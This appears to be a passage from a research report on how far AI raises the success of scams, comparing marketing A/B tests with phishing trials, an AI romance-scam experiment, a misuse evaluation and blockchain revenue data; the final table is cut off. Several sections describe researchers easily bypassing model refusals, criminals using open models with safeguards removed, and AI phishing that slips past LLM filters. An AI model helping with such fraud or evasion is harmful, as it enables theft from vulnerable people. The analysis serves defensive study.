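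Scam operators look for people who seem to have money, judging by their job, lifestyle or assets. They also look for signs that someone will be easy to manipulate, such as loneliness, eagerness to connect, quick replies and a lack of scepticism. They drop people who have little money, rarely answer, keep raising doubts or never warm to them. A shop may also stop advertising to people who don't buy, but few shops would deliberately target lonely people.

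Some cautious people remain after this screening. One victim told the researchers about refusing to invest for a long time and saying openly that it seemed risky. The scammer praised this caution, apologised for causing any discomfort, and suggested that the victim help manage the scammer's account instead. A test that sorted people by how they reacted to an opening message might have classified this victim as wary.

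The interviews show what operators look for, but not how many of their targets have these traits. They therefore don't provide the shares used in the reweighting formula, and the 40% in the earlier example is only an illustration. The researchers also found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so compounds from which few people escape may be missing from the interviews.

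According to the insiders, AI has not yet made screening unnecessary. When the researchers interviewed them, trafficked labour still cost less than running the conversations through an AI company's paid interface. The compounds also hand every promising victim to a senior specialist, who persuades the victim to invest. That specialist's time is scarce, and a target who backs out at the last moment wastes it, even if the earlier weeks of chat cost nothing. If AI becomes cheaper than forced labour, as Gressel and colleagues expect, compounds might start conversations with many more people and still pass only a few on to the specialists.

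AI also lets operators reach people they couldn't have deceived before. Interviewees said they used ChatGPT to write to targets in languages including Arabic, Spanish and Italian. If an operator had no other way to hold a convincing conversation in Italian, the uplift for Italian targets is the scam's whole success rate. As with the personalised videos, an ordinary A/B test misses this kind of gain because it measures only the difference between a good message and a better one.

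### Who is missing from the experiments

Experiments leave out many of the people scammers look for. Most persuasion studies recruit from panels of people who take surveys for money, so they miss people who ignore surveys. Tests on live advertising platforms reach those people, but the advertiser usually doesn't learn whether they are lonely, confused or desperate.

People in crisis are missing from these experiments partly because researchers have a duty to protect them. When Gressel and colleagues tested how far volunteers would trust an AI, they recruited mainly through a university and screened for severe distress. A romance scammer has a reason to seek out distressed people, because distress may make them easier to manipulate. If nobody in severe distress takes part, reweighting the results can't correct for their absence, because there is no measured effect on them to give more weight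 to.

Samples usually include some older people, and at least one trial of AI-written scam messages recruited older volunteers. But a 75-year-old who joins an online study is probably more comfortable with technology than most people of that age, and may be less isolated. Giving older participants more weight would correct the sample's age balance but not these differences.

The Kenyan experiment shows why an unrepresentative sample can matter in fraud research. Because participants needed internet access, 73% had some education beyond secondary school, and half lived in urban areas, compared with 31% of the population. Participants judged two sets of six messages, and half of them read common tips for spotting scams between the sets. The tips raised the share of scams they caught by about 8 percentage points but lowered the share of genuine messages they recognised by 7 to 9 points, and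 overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

The tips seemed to improve accuracy among better-educated people and those who used many digital financial services, but not among the less educated. The sample had a larger share of educated people than Kenya does, so it probably made the tips look more useful than they would be for the country as a whole. Kubilay and colleagues also report that the effect had the same sign in most subgroups, so the sample distorted the effect's size more than its sign. More than half of the participants said they had been scammed at some point, so an online panel can include victims, even if it misses the most isolated ones.

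### When effects are similar across groups

If AI's effect were the same for everyone, it wouldn't matter who took part in the experiment. Some evidence suggests that AI's advantage in persuasion is fairly similar across groups of people. In their experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants in 14 ways by demographic, political and psychological characteristics, producing 49 overlapping subgroups. AI was significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders in 45 of them, with an estimated lead of 3.3 to 9.0 percentage points. The other four may have been too small for a clear result.

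That is good evidence about the direction of the lead, and it also limits how much the lead's size could change. A weighted average can't fall outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so a different mix of those subgroups would still give a lead of between 3.3 and 9.0 points. This range is much narrower than the one between worlds A and B. The lead among people with an unusual combination of characteristics could still fall outside 3.3 to 9.0 points.

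Only two characteristics made a statistically clear difference to AI's lead. It was 8.7 points among people who began with less sympathy for the position and 3.7 among those who began with more, perhaps partly because the second group had less room to increase their support. It was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4). Investment fraudsters presumably prefer targets who know little about investing, so if this pattern holds for fraud, AI's lead would be somewhat larger than average among those targets.

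Other experiments have found less stability, including those by Akbulut and colleagues, where results differed between countries. The participants in the Hackenburg experiments were also all volunteers, fluent English speakers who had joined Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid online studies. They earned about £12 an hour. The researchers acknowledge that people who would not choose to have such conversations may respond differently. Scam victims also choose to reply, but a lonely person who answers a stranger's text has a different motive from someone who is paid to chat, and has no research team checking that the conversation is safe.

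Researchers also can't tell world A from world B by checking whether results are similar across subgroups. If 5% of people are susceptible in every age group, income band and political party, the shop's test will show the same 8% lift in every subgroup in both worlds. AI could still bring the fraudster either 6 or 76 extra responses per 10,000 people. To find out which, researchers would have to measure susceptibility directly, perhaps with a scam-spotting test like the Kenyan one, and compare AI's effect on people with high and low scores.

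## What stands between a more persuasive message and a successful crime?

A more persuasive message is only one part of a fraud. The fraudster also has to get an AI model to help, reach the target, get a response and then a payment, and keep the money. Marketing tests usually measure only the response. Some also record purchases or donations, but nobody is trying to stop those payments.

The money a fraud brings in is a product:

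Money kept = messages sent × share delivered × share of recipients who respond × share of responders who pay × average amount kept per payment

Dividing each quantity's value with AI by its value without AI gives the total uplift as a ratio:

Total uplift = volume ratio × delivery ratio × response ratio × payment ratio × value ratio

A ratio of 1 means that AI makes no difference at that stage. A model's refusal lowers the volume ratio if it leads the criminal to send fewer messages, and lowers the response ratio if the criminal switches to a worse model, so refusals have no separate ratio.

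The largest gain in the New York University and Emory banner test was 19%, or a response ratio of 1.19. The table combines this ratio with invented figures for volume and delivery, and with assumed payment and value ratios of 1.

| | Volume | Delivery | Response | Total uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves only the response | 1 | 1 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Filters also stop half the messages that used to get through | 1 | 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.6 |
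| The fraudster also sends ten times as many messages | 10 | 0.5 | 1.19 | 6 |

AI reduces the fraudster's takings by 40% in the second row and multiplies them by six in the third. Measuring the response ratio more precisely would hardly help anyone choose between these totals.

Delivery halves in this example only because the filters catch AI-written messages more often than human-written ones. A filter that blocks both at the same rate doesn't change AI's percentage lift in responses, however strict it is. Suppose a fraudster sends a million messages, and 1% of the people who receive one respond, or 1.19% if AI wrote it. With no filter, the fraudster gets 10,000 responses without AI and 11,900 with it. A filter that stops 99% of all messages reduces these to 100 and 119. AI's lift is 19% in both cases, but the filter cuts the extra responses from 1,900 to 19. Strong filters are therefore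 a good reason to expect few extra victims, but not to expect a small percentage lift.

### Losses in a real spam campaign

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured the losses at each stage for spam from Storm, a network of computers that criminals had infected and controlled remotely. The researchers ran some of the machines that passed orders to the others. They changed the links in emails that would have gone out anyway, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the criminals' website.

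One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Another told people they had received an electronic postcard and had to install a program, which was malicious in the criminals' version.

| | Pharmacy | Postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Purchases or installations | 28 | 316 |

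About three quarters of the nearly 350 million pharmacy emails never got past the mail server, for reasons such as an invalid address or a blocked sender. Of those that did, about one in 8,000 led to a visit, and one visit in 376 led to an attempted purchase. The 28 attempted purchases would have brought in $2,731.88. A 19% higher response rate would have added about five sales, worth roughly $520.

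Lawful senders lost far fewer people between sending a message and getting a response. Kanich and colleagues cite an industry figure of 2.15% for the average response rate to paper advertising mail, about 700 times the rate at which the pharmacy emails led to visits. Filters explain some of this gap, but the products and the senders' reputations also differed.

The postcard emails produced about 1.5 times as many visits per email as the pharmacy emails, but 47 times as many conversions. Installing a free program requires less of people than buying pills from a stranger, so one postcard visit in 12 ended in an installation. An advertising test that measured only clicks would have missed nearly all the difference between the two campaigns.

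Kanich and colleagues measured where one spam operation lost its targets. They warn strongly against using their conversion rates in any other context, and both spam and filters have changed since 2008, so the figures don't show what a fraudster should expect today.

### When multiplying the ratios goes wrong

The formula is exact if all the figures come from the same campaign and each rate counts only the messages or people left after the previous stage. It becomes unreliable when the response ratio comes from a marketing test and the delivery ratio from a test of spam filters, because a change at one stage often affects another.

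A message can draw more replies while a smaller share of repliers pay. In the earlier example of a scammer choosing between two emails, the plausible email had a response ratio of 20, but only 1.5% of its repliers paid, compared with 20% for the other email. That is a payment ratio of 0.075, so total payments rose by only half. Assuming a payment ratio of 1 would have overestimated the number of payments about thirteenfold.

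Higher volume can reduce delivery. When one of Storm's computers appeared on a widely used blacklist, most of the mail domains the researchers examined accepted less of its spam than before. The researchers could not tell how much of the drop came from the blacklist rather than from other defences that react to sustained spamming. If sending ten times as many messages cut delivery to a twentieth instead of a half, the sixfold gain in the table would turn back into a 40% loss. A sender can also run out of new people to email. The pharmacy campaign sent 347.6 million emails to 213.8 million different addresses, and a second copy is probably worth less than the first.

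Delivery also determines who can respond. Only about 0.007% of the pharmacy emails sent to the researchers' own Gmail accounts reached the inbox. If every provider had filtered that well, about 24,000 emails would have reached an inbox, and nearly half of those would have had to lead to a visit to account for the visits. That is implausible, so most visitors probably had weaker filters, and they may also have had less practice at spotting spam. Countries that responded readily to one kind of spam tended to respond readily to the other, which Kanich and colleagues attribute mainly to differences in filtering and user education. The response ratio that matters for fraud is AI's effect on people whose filters don't protect them, and a marketing test doesn't identify those people.

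### Model refusals

An AI model will almost always write a sales message for a shop. It may refuse to help a fraudster, although many parts of a scam, such as a friendly greeting or a polite payment reminder, look harmless on their own.

Refusals did little to stop the researchers in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that researches people online and writes each of them a deceptive email, and they tested it on 101 volunteers. They report that they easily bypassed the models' safeguards and that the models never refused to gather information about a target. They mainly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so the result may not hold for newer models.

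Criminals can also avoid the best-protected models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that attackers are using cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, and buying access to commercial models from illegal resellers. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike as saying of older open models that "the safeguards are easy to overcome". Refusals may therefore push criminals towards weaker models more than they stop them from using AI.

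It is uncertain how much persuasiveness criminals lose by switching to models that anyone can download. Salvi and colleagues ran their e-book experiment with five models, including two of this kind, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b, and found no significant differences between the models in how often people chose the promoted books. But each model had only about 80 participants per condition, so the experiment could have missed a difference of 15 percentage points.

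### Spam filters and advertising review

Lawful marketers also have to get past spam filters, but they usually write from a known address to people who have dealt with them before. Most marketing tests don't measure delivery, because they include only people who saw the message.

Whether AI makes a fraudulent email more or less likely to get through depends on the filter. Heiding and colleagues asked language models to rate how suspicious emails were, and counted an email as caught if its score passed 50%. GPT-4o caught 69% of the conventional phishing emails but only 15% of the AI-written emails aimed at real people. With GPT-4o as the filter, the AI-written emails would have been 2.7 times as likely to get through as the conventional ones (85% versus 31%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 81% of the conventional emails and all 51 of the AI-written ones, which would make that ratio close to zero.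 In a larger test of 381 emails, Claude's accuracy was 97.25%.

The samples were small, and working filters also use information about the sender. Still, the result gives reason not to assume that filters either cancel AI's advantage or leave it unchanged. Screening costs $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails, while the AI and other fixed costs of producing 1,000 of the phishing emails come to about $50. But defenders also have to screen everyone's legitimate mail, which raises their costs.

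Scammers who buy ads have to pass the platform's review instead. Reuters obtained internal Meta documents about this review, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces its articles. In December 2024, Meta estimated that it was showing users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Suspicious advertisers below that threshold could stay if they paid more in ad auctions.

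These advertisers use the same auctions and personalisation as lawful ones. According to the documents, people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system is designed to match advertisements to users' interests. A platform's own A/B test, including its targeting, therefore resembles this kind of fraud fairly closely.

Meta disputes parts of this account. It projected that scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, but its spokesman, Andy Stone, called that estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

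A crackdown on advertisers in China suggests how much strict review can matter. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta internally called China its top "scam exporting nation". In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese revenue that came from scams and other banned advertisements from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team and let new Chinese advertising agencies join again, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. The figures include gambling and pornography, so the change in fraud alone might have been larger or smaller.

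Advertising review is therefore a weaker barrier than one might expect, and its strength depends partly on how much money the platform is willing to spend or lose. But the documents don't show whether AI-made scam advertisements pass review more often than human-made ones, so the delivery ratio for advertisements is unknown.

### Suspicious targets

Salvi and colleagues tested whether people resist a chatbot when they know it is trying to influence them. They warned one group that the chatbot would promote some of the books and clearly labeled those books "Sponsored." In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of people who got neither the warning nor the label. The 5.7-point drop was not statistically significant, but the standard errors are compatible with a true drop of up to about 12 points.

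The warning did make people somewhat better at recognising promotion. Their average accuracy in naming the promoted books was 35.1%, about twice that of the unwarned group. Only 22.3% of the unwarned group noticed any steering, but those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured.

This is weak evidence about how people would respond to a scam warning. A "Sponsored" label means that someone paid for promotion, not that the book is bad, and the participants lost nothing by choosing a sponsored book. A warning that the caller does not work for the bank gives people a much better reason to stop. The content of a label matters, since banner advertisements labelled as AI-made drew far fewer clicks.

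The experiment also had no human salesperson, so it doesn't show whether AI overcomes suspicion better than a person does. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political opinions come closer to testing this. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. But disagreeing with a policy is different from suspecting that a stranger is a thief, and the participants had no reason to think they could lose anything by talking.

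### Banks and police

When a customer buys from a shop, the bank normally lets the payment through, and the shop keeps the money unless the customer returns the goods. If a payment to a fraudster looks unusual, the bank may delay it, question the customer or freeze the receiving account. Police may later trace the money.

AI could raise or lower the payment and value ratios. A victim who trusts the fraudster completely may ignore the bank's warning, so a more persuasive AI could help the fraudster at this stage too. But if AI persuades victims to send larger sums and banks check large payments more carefully, the fraudster loses some of that gain. Donating part of a £1 bonus involves no such check, so the charity experiment can't show which effect is bigger.

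In one case from the Reuters articles, several barriers failed in turn. Someone took over a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter's Facebook account and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme to her friends. By her estimate, Meta received more than 100 reports about the account before taking it offline, over a month later. One former colleague lost C$40,000 because he thought he was talking to a friend. An investigator helped trace C$65,000 of the victims' money to Nigeria, but said it had gone into bank accounts "that we can't touch".

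The case shows that a stolen identity can get past a target's suspicion without unusually persuasive writing. One case can't show how often police recover money, and nothing in the account suggests that the fraudster used AI. Slow reporting systems are also common enough to matter. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them.

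### Volume and cost against quality

AI may help criminals mainly by making messages cheaper, even if it doesn't make them better. Heiding and colleagues estimated how profitable their phishing emails would be for a criminal:

Profit per email = (chance of a click × chance that a click brings in money × amount gained) − cost of the worker's time − fixed costs

The AI's emails drew clicks about as often as human experts' emails, so expected revenue per email was almost identical. The table uses the middle estimate for the share of clicks that bring in money (2.35%), a gain of $136 from each of those clicks, and a wage of $2.25 an hour, roughly the global average.

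| | Human expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time per email | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Emails per hour | 2 | 60 |
| Expected revenue per email | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Fixed costs per email | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Profit per hour, after wages | $1.20 | $98 |

The response ratio is about 1 and the volume ratio is 30. An A/B test of these emails would have shown no uplift, even though the AI raised hourly profit from almost nothing to $98.

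The size of that profit is very uncertain, because Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a phishing click brings in money. They instead used conversion rates from lawful industries, which ranged from 0.6% for property to 7.9% for food and drink, with a median of 2.35%, and they say the rate for crime may differ. So even a direct study of phishing relied on marketing data for the step after the click. Both Storm campaigns fall outside that range. In the pharmacy campaign, 0.27% of visits led to a purchase, and in the postcard campaign, 8.3% led to an installation, which earned the criminals no money directly. On the model's other assumptions, AI phishing is worthwhile for someone who could earn $2.25 an hour elsewhere only if at least about 0.12% of clicks bring in money. For someone on an average American wage, the threshold is about 0.86%.

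The model also omits the time it takes to turn a click into money. If each click requires another 30 minutes of a person's work, the average time per email rises to about 46 minutes for the human expert and 17 minutes for the AI, and the volume ratio falls from 30 to 2.7. The ratio stays high only if AI can do the later work too. The model treats spam filters as a cost of about a cent per email and doesn't count the messages they block. It also ignores that people and companies may adapt, so Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the large profits may be short-lived.

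Building the tool also costs an estimated $16,120, or 260 hours of an engineer's time. At the global wage, a criminal would have to target about 9,900 people to recover that cost if 2.35% of clicks paid off, and about 45,900 if only 0.6% did. This upfront cost favours organised groups over individuals, unless someone sells the finished tool.

The volume ratio also depends on whom AI is helping. In 2008, the retail price of sending spam was a little under $80 per million emails, while the fixed costs of the AI phishing emails are about $50,000 per million. A bulk spammer who switched to them on the same budget would send far fewer messages and have to earn much more from each. The savings benefit criminals who already wrote to people individually, or who wanted to but couldn't afford it.

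Labour is an even larger cost in long conversations. The charity experiment compared how much an AI and a canvasser raised per conversation, so it didn't measure the advantage of an AI being able to hold thousands of conversations at once. An AI held to human speed and message length only tied with champion debaters, but even that would be valuable to a fraudster who can't hire such a debater for every target.

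Recent evidence from hacking, which exploits flaws in software rather than persuading people, also suggests that cost and speed matter more than novelty. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency still called the tools "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. It added that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

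That statement describes the attacks so far, not the limits of the technology. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that a week later the agency called new test results "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built.

CyberScoop reports that hacking at such speed and scale also creates a lot of "noise" that defenders can track. Storm's computers ended up on blacklists in a similar way. The agency warns that attacks may become harder to track if the makers of future tools prioritize stealth.

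## What do direct studies of AI in scams show, and do they agree with the marketing results?

Experiments that imitate scams mostly point in the same direction as the marketing experiments. AI wrote single emails that worked about as well as a skilled person's, and it did better than people in a long conversation. The effect sizes are much harder to compare, because only two of the direct studies below tested AI against humans doing the same job, and they had 123 participants between them. The others measured other things, such as how useful a model's answers would be to a fraudster.

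### One phishing trial, two answers

The trial by Heiding and colleagues is the closest thing to an A/B test of a scam. They recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, and randomly assigned each to receive one of four kinds of phishing email, with about 25 people per group.

| Email | People who clicked | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic scam email | 3 | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 13 | 54% |
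| Written by AI | 14 | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 14 | 56% |

The size of the uplift depends on whose writing the AI replaces. A spammer who switched from the generic email to AI would get 4.5 times the click-through rate, but a fraudster who already wrote as well as the experts would gain no clicks. Both comparisons use the same 14 clicks.

Neither answer is precise, because the trial had so few people. By a standard calculation, the true value behind the 4.5 figure could be anywhere between 1.5 and 14. The AI emails' true click-through rate could be anywhere from 40% below the experts' to 65% above it, so the trial could easily have missed an increase like the 19% one in the banner test.

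The generic email began as real spam, which the researchers reworded until email programs stopped blocking it. It mentioned a seminar, which suited a university audience. The researchers had expected fewer than 5% of people to click. If 5% had clicked, the AI's emails would have done about 11 times as well as the generic one. But the experts' email also did 4.5 times as well as the generic one, so most of the AI's advantage probably comes from tailoring a message to its readers, which people can do too, though it takes little effort with AI.

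The experts, who were the researchers themselves, sent one email about a multidisciplinary research project to all 24 people in their group. The AI looked up each of its targets online and wrote them a separate email. One email could appeal to the experts' whole group because its members were students and researchers, and Heiding and colleagues doubt that it would work on a more varied audience. AI might therefore outperform experts if the targets had less in common. The shared email also complicates the cost model, which assumes the expert spends 30 minutes on each email. That is roughly how long it takes to research and write to one person, but the experts' click-through rate comes from the shared email.

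A mistake may also have raised the experts' click rate. In 11 of their 24 emails, the link accidentally covered 25 extra words. Eight of those 11 people clicked, compared with five of the other 13. This difference could easily be chance. But if the larger link did attract clicks, the intended email would have had a click rate of about 38%, and the AI's 54% would be a lift of 40%.

The trial tested whether people would click a link that led to a survey, so nobody had the opportunity to give away a password or send money. Participants had signed up to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. The researchers also dropped generic emails that spam filters had blocked in a pilot, so the trial leaves out any advantage AI might have in getting past those filters.

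Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the AI emails, and GPT-4o gathered the information about each target. The paper appeared in February 2026, but an earlier version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), has the same click-through rates, so the data are about two years old. AI phishing had been improving quickly, and Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of the AI's emails needed no changes, up from 25% in their 2023 study. The tie with the experts is therefore better evidence of what AI could do in 2024 than of what it can do now.

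### Older volunteers and the missing baseline

Many fraudsters look for victims other than students and researchers. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link, which the researchers counted as being deceived.

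This trial shows that AI can write emails that fool some older people, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show how many people the same criminals would have fooled without AI. If human-written emails would also have deceived 11% of these volunteers, the uplift was zero, and if they would have deceived 2%, it was very large.

The security company Proofpoint studied millions of test phishing emails that its clients sent to their own staff and found that 5.8% succeeded, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management (2025). Reuters also collaborated on the trial. This outside figure looks like a baseline, and next to it, 11% makes AI look almost twice as effective as an ordinary phishing email.

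But the 11% is a share of people, most of whom received more than one email, so it can't be compared directly with the 5.8%, which is a share of emails. The researchers sent the older volunteers 268 emails and got 12 clicks, or 4.5% per email. The AI emails therefore did slightly worse than Proofpoint's, though the difference is within the margin of error. Even this comparison is weak evidence about AI, because Proofpoint's figure describes employees at work, whose employers may have trained them to spot phishing, and some of the companies may have used AI to write their tests.

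The trial's figure could be too low or too high. Heiding and Lermen think the volunteers may have been unusually cautious because they knew they were in a study of emails and then received several within a few days. But Reuters' reporters chose nine of the dozens of emails that the chatbots wrote, picking those that seemed most likely to deceive people. A typical AI email would probably do worse than those nine, although a criminal would choose too.

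The results by model could be misread in a similar way. The 91 emails written by Meta's AI drew eight clicks, while the 73 written by ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew none. But the emails also made different offers, such as free coffee or a discount programme, and Carrier Management notes that the study was not designed to compare the chatbots.

### A week of conversation

Gressel and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to a romance scam. Twenty-two volunteers messaged two partners on WhatsApp over seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both partners followed the same plan for building trust, which the researchers based on scammers' handbooks.

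On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless phone app. About 46% installed the app that the AI recommended, and 18% installed the one that the human recommended. At roughly this point in a real scam, the criminal gets the victim to install a fake investment platform. But installing a free app risks almost nothing, and advertisers routinely try to get people to do it, so even this very scam-like experiment measured an ordinary marketing conversion. Gressel and colleagues say that the 46% reflects trust and does not predict how many people would lose money.

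The percentages correspond to ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human's. Because the same people received both requests, the strength of this evidence depends on how many of them installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If none of them did, it would arise about 18% of the time. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted.

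Another reason to think the experiment overstates AI's lead over real scammers is that its human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their normal work. Workers in scam compounds may have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. Gressel and colleagues accept that a criminal syndicate would probably do better than these recruits. The professional canvassers in the charity experiment were a stronger baseline.

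Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more overall, most clearly in emotional trust, although two of the four scales showed no statistically significant difference. They typically sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI, and one called it "a very good listener". The agent could restart a conversation after a long silence, and it had no other job. Some of its advantage may therefore come from being available and attentive rather than from arguing well, though a fraudster would benefit either way. The AI in the political debates similarly gained from writing more.

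The experiment left out the beginning and the end of a scam. The researchers told volunteers to talk to both partners every day, so the result doesn't show whether an AI could get a stranger to reply. Real romance scams often last for months, and the compounds have a specialist make the final request for money. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew, though the researchers say their reasons were unrelated to the study.

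Automatic filters might be less effective against this kind of scam than against phishing emails. Gressel and colleagues tested three content filters on 250 AI-written romance-baiting conversations, and none correctly identified any of them. A filter that caught 98% of tax scams missed these because almost every message was friendly and supportive. Like a marketing conversation, the long middle of a romance scam faces little filtering.

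### Help for the offender

*An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, seems to contradict these trials. It concludes that text-based models currently provide "limited operational uplift for fraud". It summarises research by Mai and colleagues, who asked 14 models for help with romance scams, the impersonation of company bosses, and identity theft.

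For each crime, the researchers imagined an offender without technical skills, an offender with them, and an organised group. They asked the model 12 fixed questions, two for each of the six stages of a fraud. Another AI model graded the 20,088 answers from 1 to 6 on how ready they were to use.

| Grade | What the answer provides |
|---|---|
| 1 | A refusal or nothing |
| 2 | Generic information |
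| 3 | A draft that needs more work |
| 4 | Material ready for immediate use |
| 5 or 6 | A tool that carries out tasks with some or very little human direction |

88.5% of the answers scored 1 or 2, and only 5.6% scored 4 or more. But the evaluation involved no victims, and the scale doesn't measure persuasiveness. An email that would fool half its readers and one that would fool nobody could both score 4 if both were ready to send.

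The evaluation and the trials are compatible because they measured different things. Heiding and colleagues supplied the expertise themselves by building the tool, writing its instructions and running the campaign, and then measured how the targets responded. Mai and colleagues measured how much of the work a model would do for an offender who asked. A model could write excellent emails for a competent fraudster and still be of little use to someone who doesn't know how to plan a fraud, disguise an identity or avoid detection.

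The grades reflect how willing a model was to help as well as how able it was. On the half of the questions that did not openly state a criminal purpose, a small open model with its safeguards removed had the highest average usability score, about 3.3. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable system, had the lowest, about 1.5. Among models without safeguards, 22.5% of answers scored 4 or more. An average over all 14 models therefore understates what an offender who picks the most helpful one could get.

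Calling the result "uplift" also overstates what the evaluation measured, because nobody attempted the same tasks without AI. A second scale compared each answer with what a web search would provide, and 67.5% of answers scored no better than a basic search. However, this comparison relied on experts' judgement of what a search would find, not on actual searches. The researchers say that a real comparison would strengthen their conclusions. The evaluation also covered only text, while much of the reported fraud involving AI uses fake images, audio or video.

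Marketing experiments have no equivalent of this evaluation. A company that runs an A/B test already knows how to sell, so the test can't show whether AI would turn a beginner into a competent salesperson. If AI's main effect on crime is to let more people commit fraud, A/B tests won't measure it.

### Evidence from real offenders

Starting in late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 people from inside the scam industry about AI use, and all of them reported using ChatGPT every day. Workers used it mainly to improve the tone of their messages, translate, and draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35% described more automated uses, such as generating opening messages or letting one worker hold several conversations at once.

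The syndicates presumably think these tools are worth having, and one of their AI specialists told the researchers that AI saves time and makes scripts more convincing. But this doesn't measure how much more money they make with AI, and since everyone in this group used ChatGPT, there were no non-users to compare them with.

Counts of AI scams don't measure the effect either. TRM Labs' *AI-enabled Fraud*, an article by a company that traces cryptocurrency, says that reports of scams involving generative AI on the company's own public reporting platform rose by 456% in the year to April 2025. They could have risen because criminals used AI more, because victims became better at recognising it, or because more people knew about the platform. Even if the whole increase came from criminals using AI more, they might have stolen the same amount without it.

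Payments offer a more direct measure. Many scammers take cryptocurrency, and anyone can inspect the blockchain, the public ledger that records these transactions. In *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, Burns Koven (2026) gave a US Senate committee findings from her company, Chainalysis, based on this ledger. Scam operations that had visibly bought AI tools from Chinese vendors took an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 taken by operations with no visible purchase.

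This matches the 4.5 in the phishing trial only by coincidence. The phishing figure is a ratio of click-through rates between groups that the researchers assigned at random, while the Chainalysis figure is a ratio of revenue between groups that chose whether to buy AI. Large, well-run operations are probably more likely to buy it.

Even if AI had no effect on what a scam takes, buyers of AI tools could still take far more on average than non-buyers if large operations were more likely to buy them. Suppose one operation in ten takes $5 million and each of the others takes $500,000. If 60% of the large operations and 5% of the small ones buy AI tools, the average buyer will have taken about $3.1 million and the average non-buyer about $700,000. These figures are invented, but the gap between them is close to the one Burns Koven reports.

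Other figures in the testimony suggest that something like this is happening. By the same kind of comparison, scams that use phishing kits (ready-made fake websites and related software) are "688 times more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and those that buy social media accounts in bulk are 238 times more effective. A kit is unlikely to multiply a fraudster's income by 688. More plausibly, the biggest operations buy kits, accounts and AI, and would take far more money than small ones whatever they bought.

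The comparison also puts some AI users in the wrong group. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers pay for AI through ordinary channels, which leave no trace on the blockchain. An operation whose workers all use ChatGPT could therefore count as having no AI. If AI does raise revenue, this error would hide some of the effect. The true effect could then be larger than the data suggest, although the difference in size between the groups biases the comparison in the opposite direction. The vendors also sell face-swapping and deepfake software, so the figures don't isolate the value of AI-written text.

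Burns Koven suggests that AI is making the larger scams more persuasive. Scam operations with visible AI purchases had a median revenue of $4,838 a day, compared with $518 for the others, and received an average of 35.1 payments a day, compared with 3.89. Both figures are about nine times as high, so the payments themselves were not noticeably larger, at roughly $138 each for the operations that bought AI and $133 for the others (these estimates are rough because they divide a median by an average). The operations that bought AI may have received more payments because they persuaded a larger share of their targets, or because they contacted more people.

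Companies' phishing tests avoid some of these problems because the company decides who receives which email. But Proofpoint's 5.8% is an overall success rate that doesn't separate AI-written emails from human-written ones. Counts of blocked attacks don't isolate AI's effect either. The bank BMO told Reuters that it stops 150,000 to 200,000 phishing emails a month aimed at its employees, and the head of its cyberfraud unit is convinced that criminals are using AI to send them faster. He may be right, but hiring more people could produce the same count.

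### The two sets of results side by side

The table matches the scam studies with marketing results that have a similar format and baseline. A dash means that no study discussed here fits.

| Format | Baseline | Marketing result | Scam result |
|---|---|---|---|
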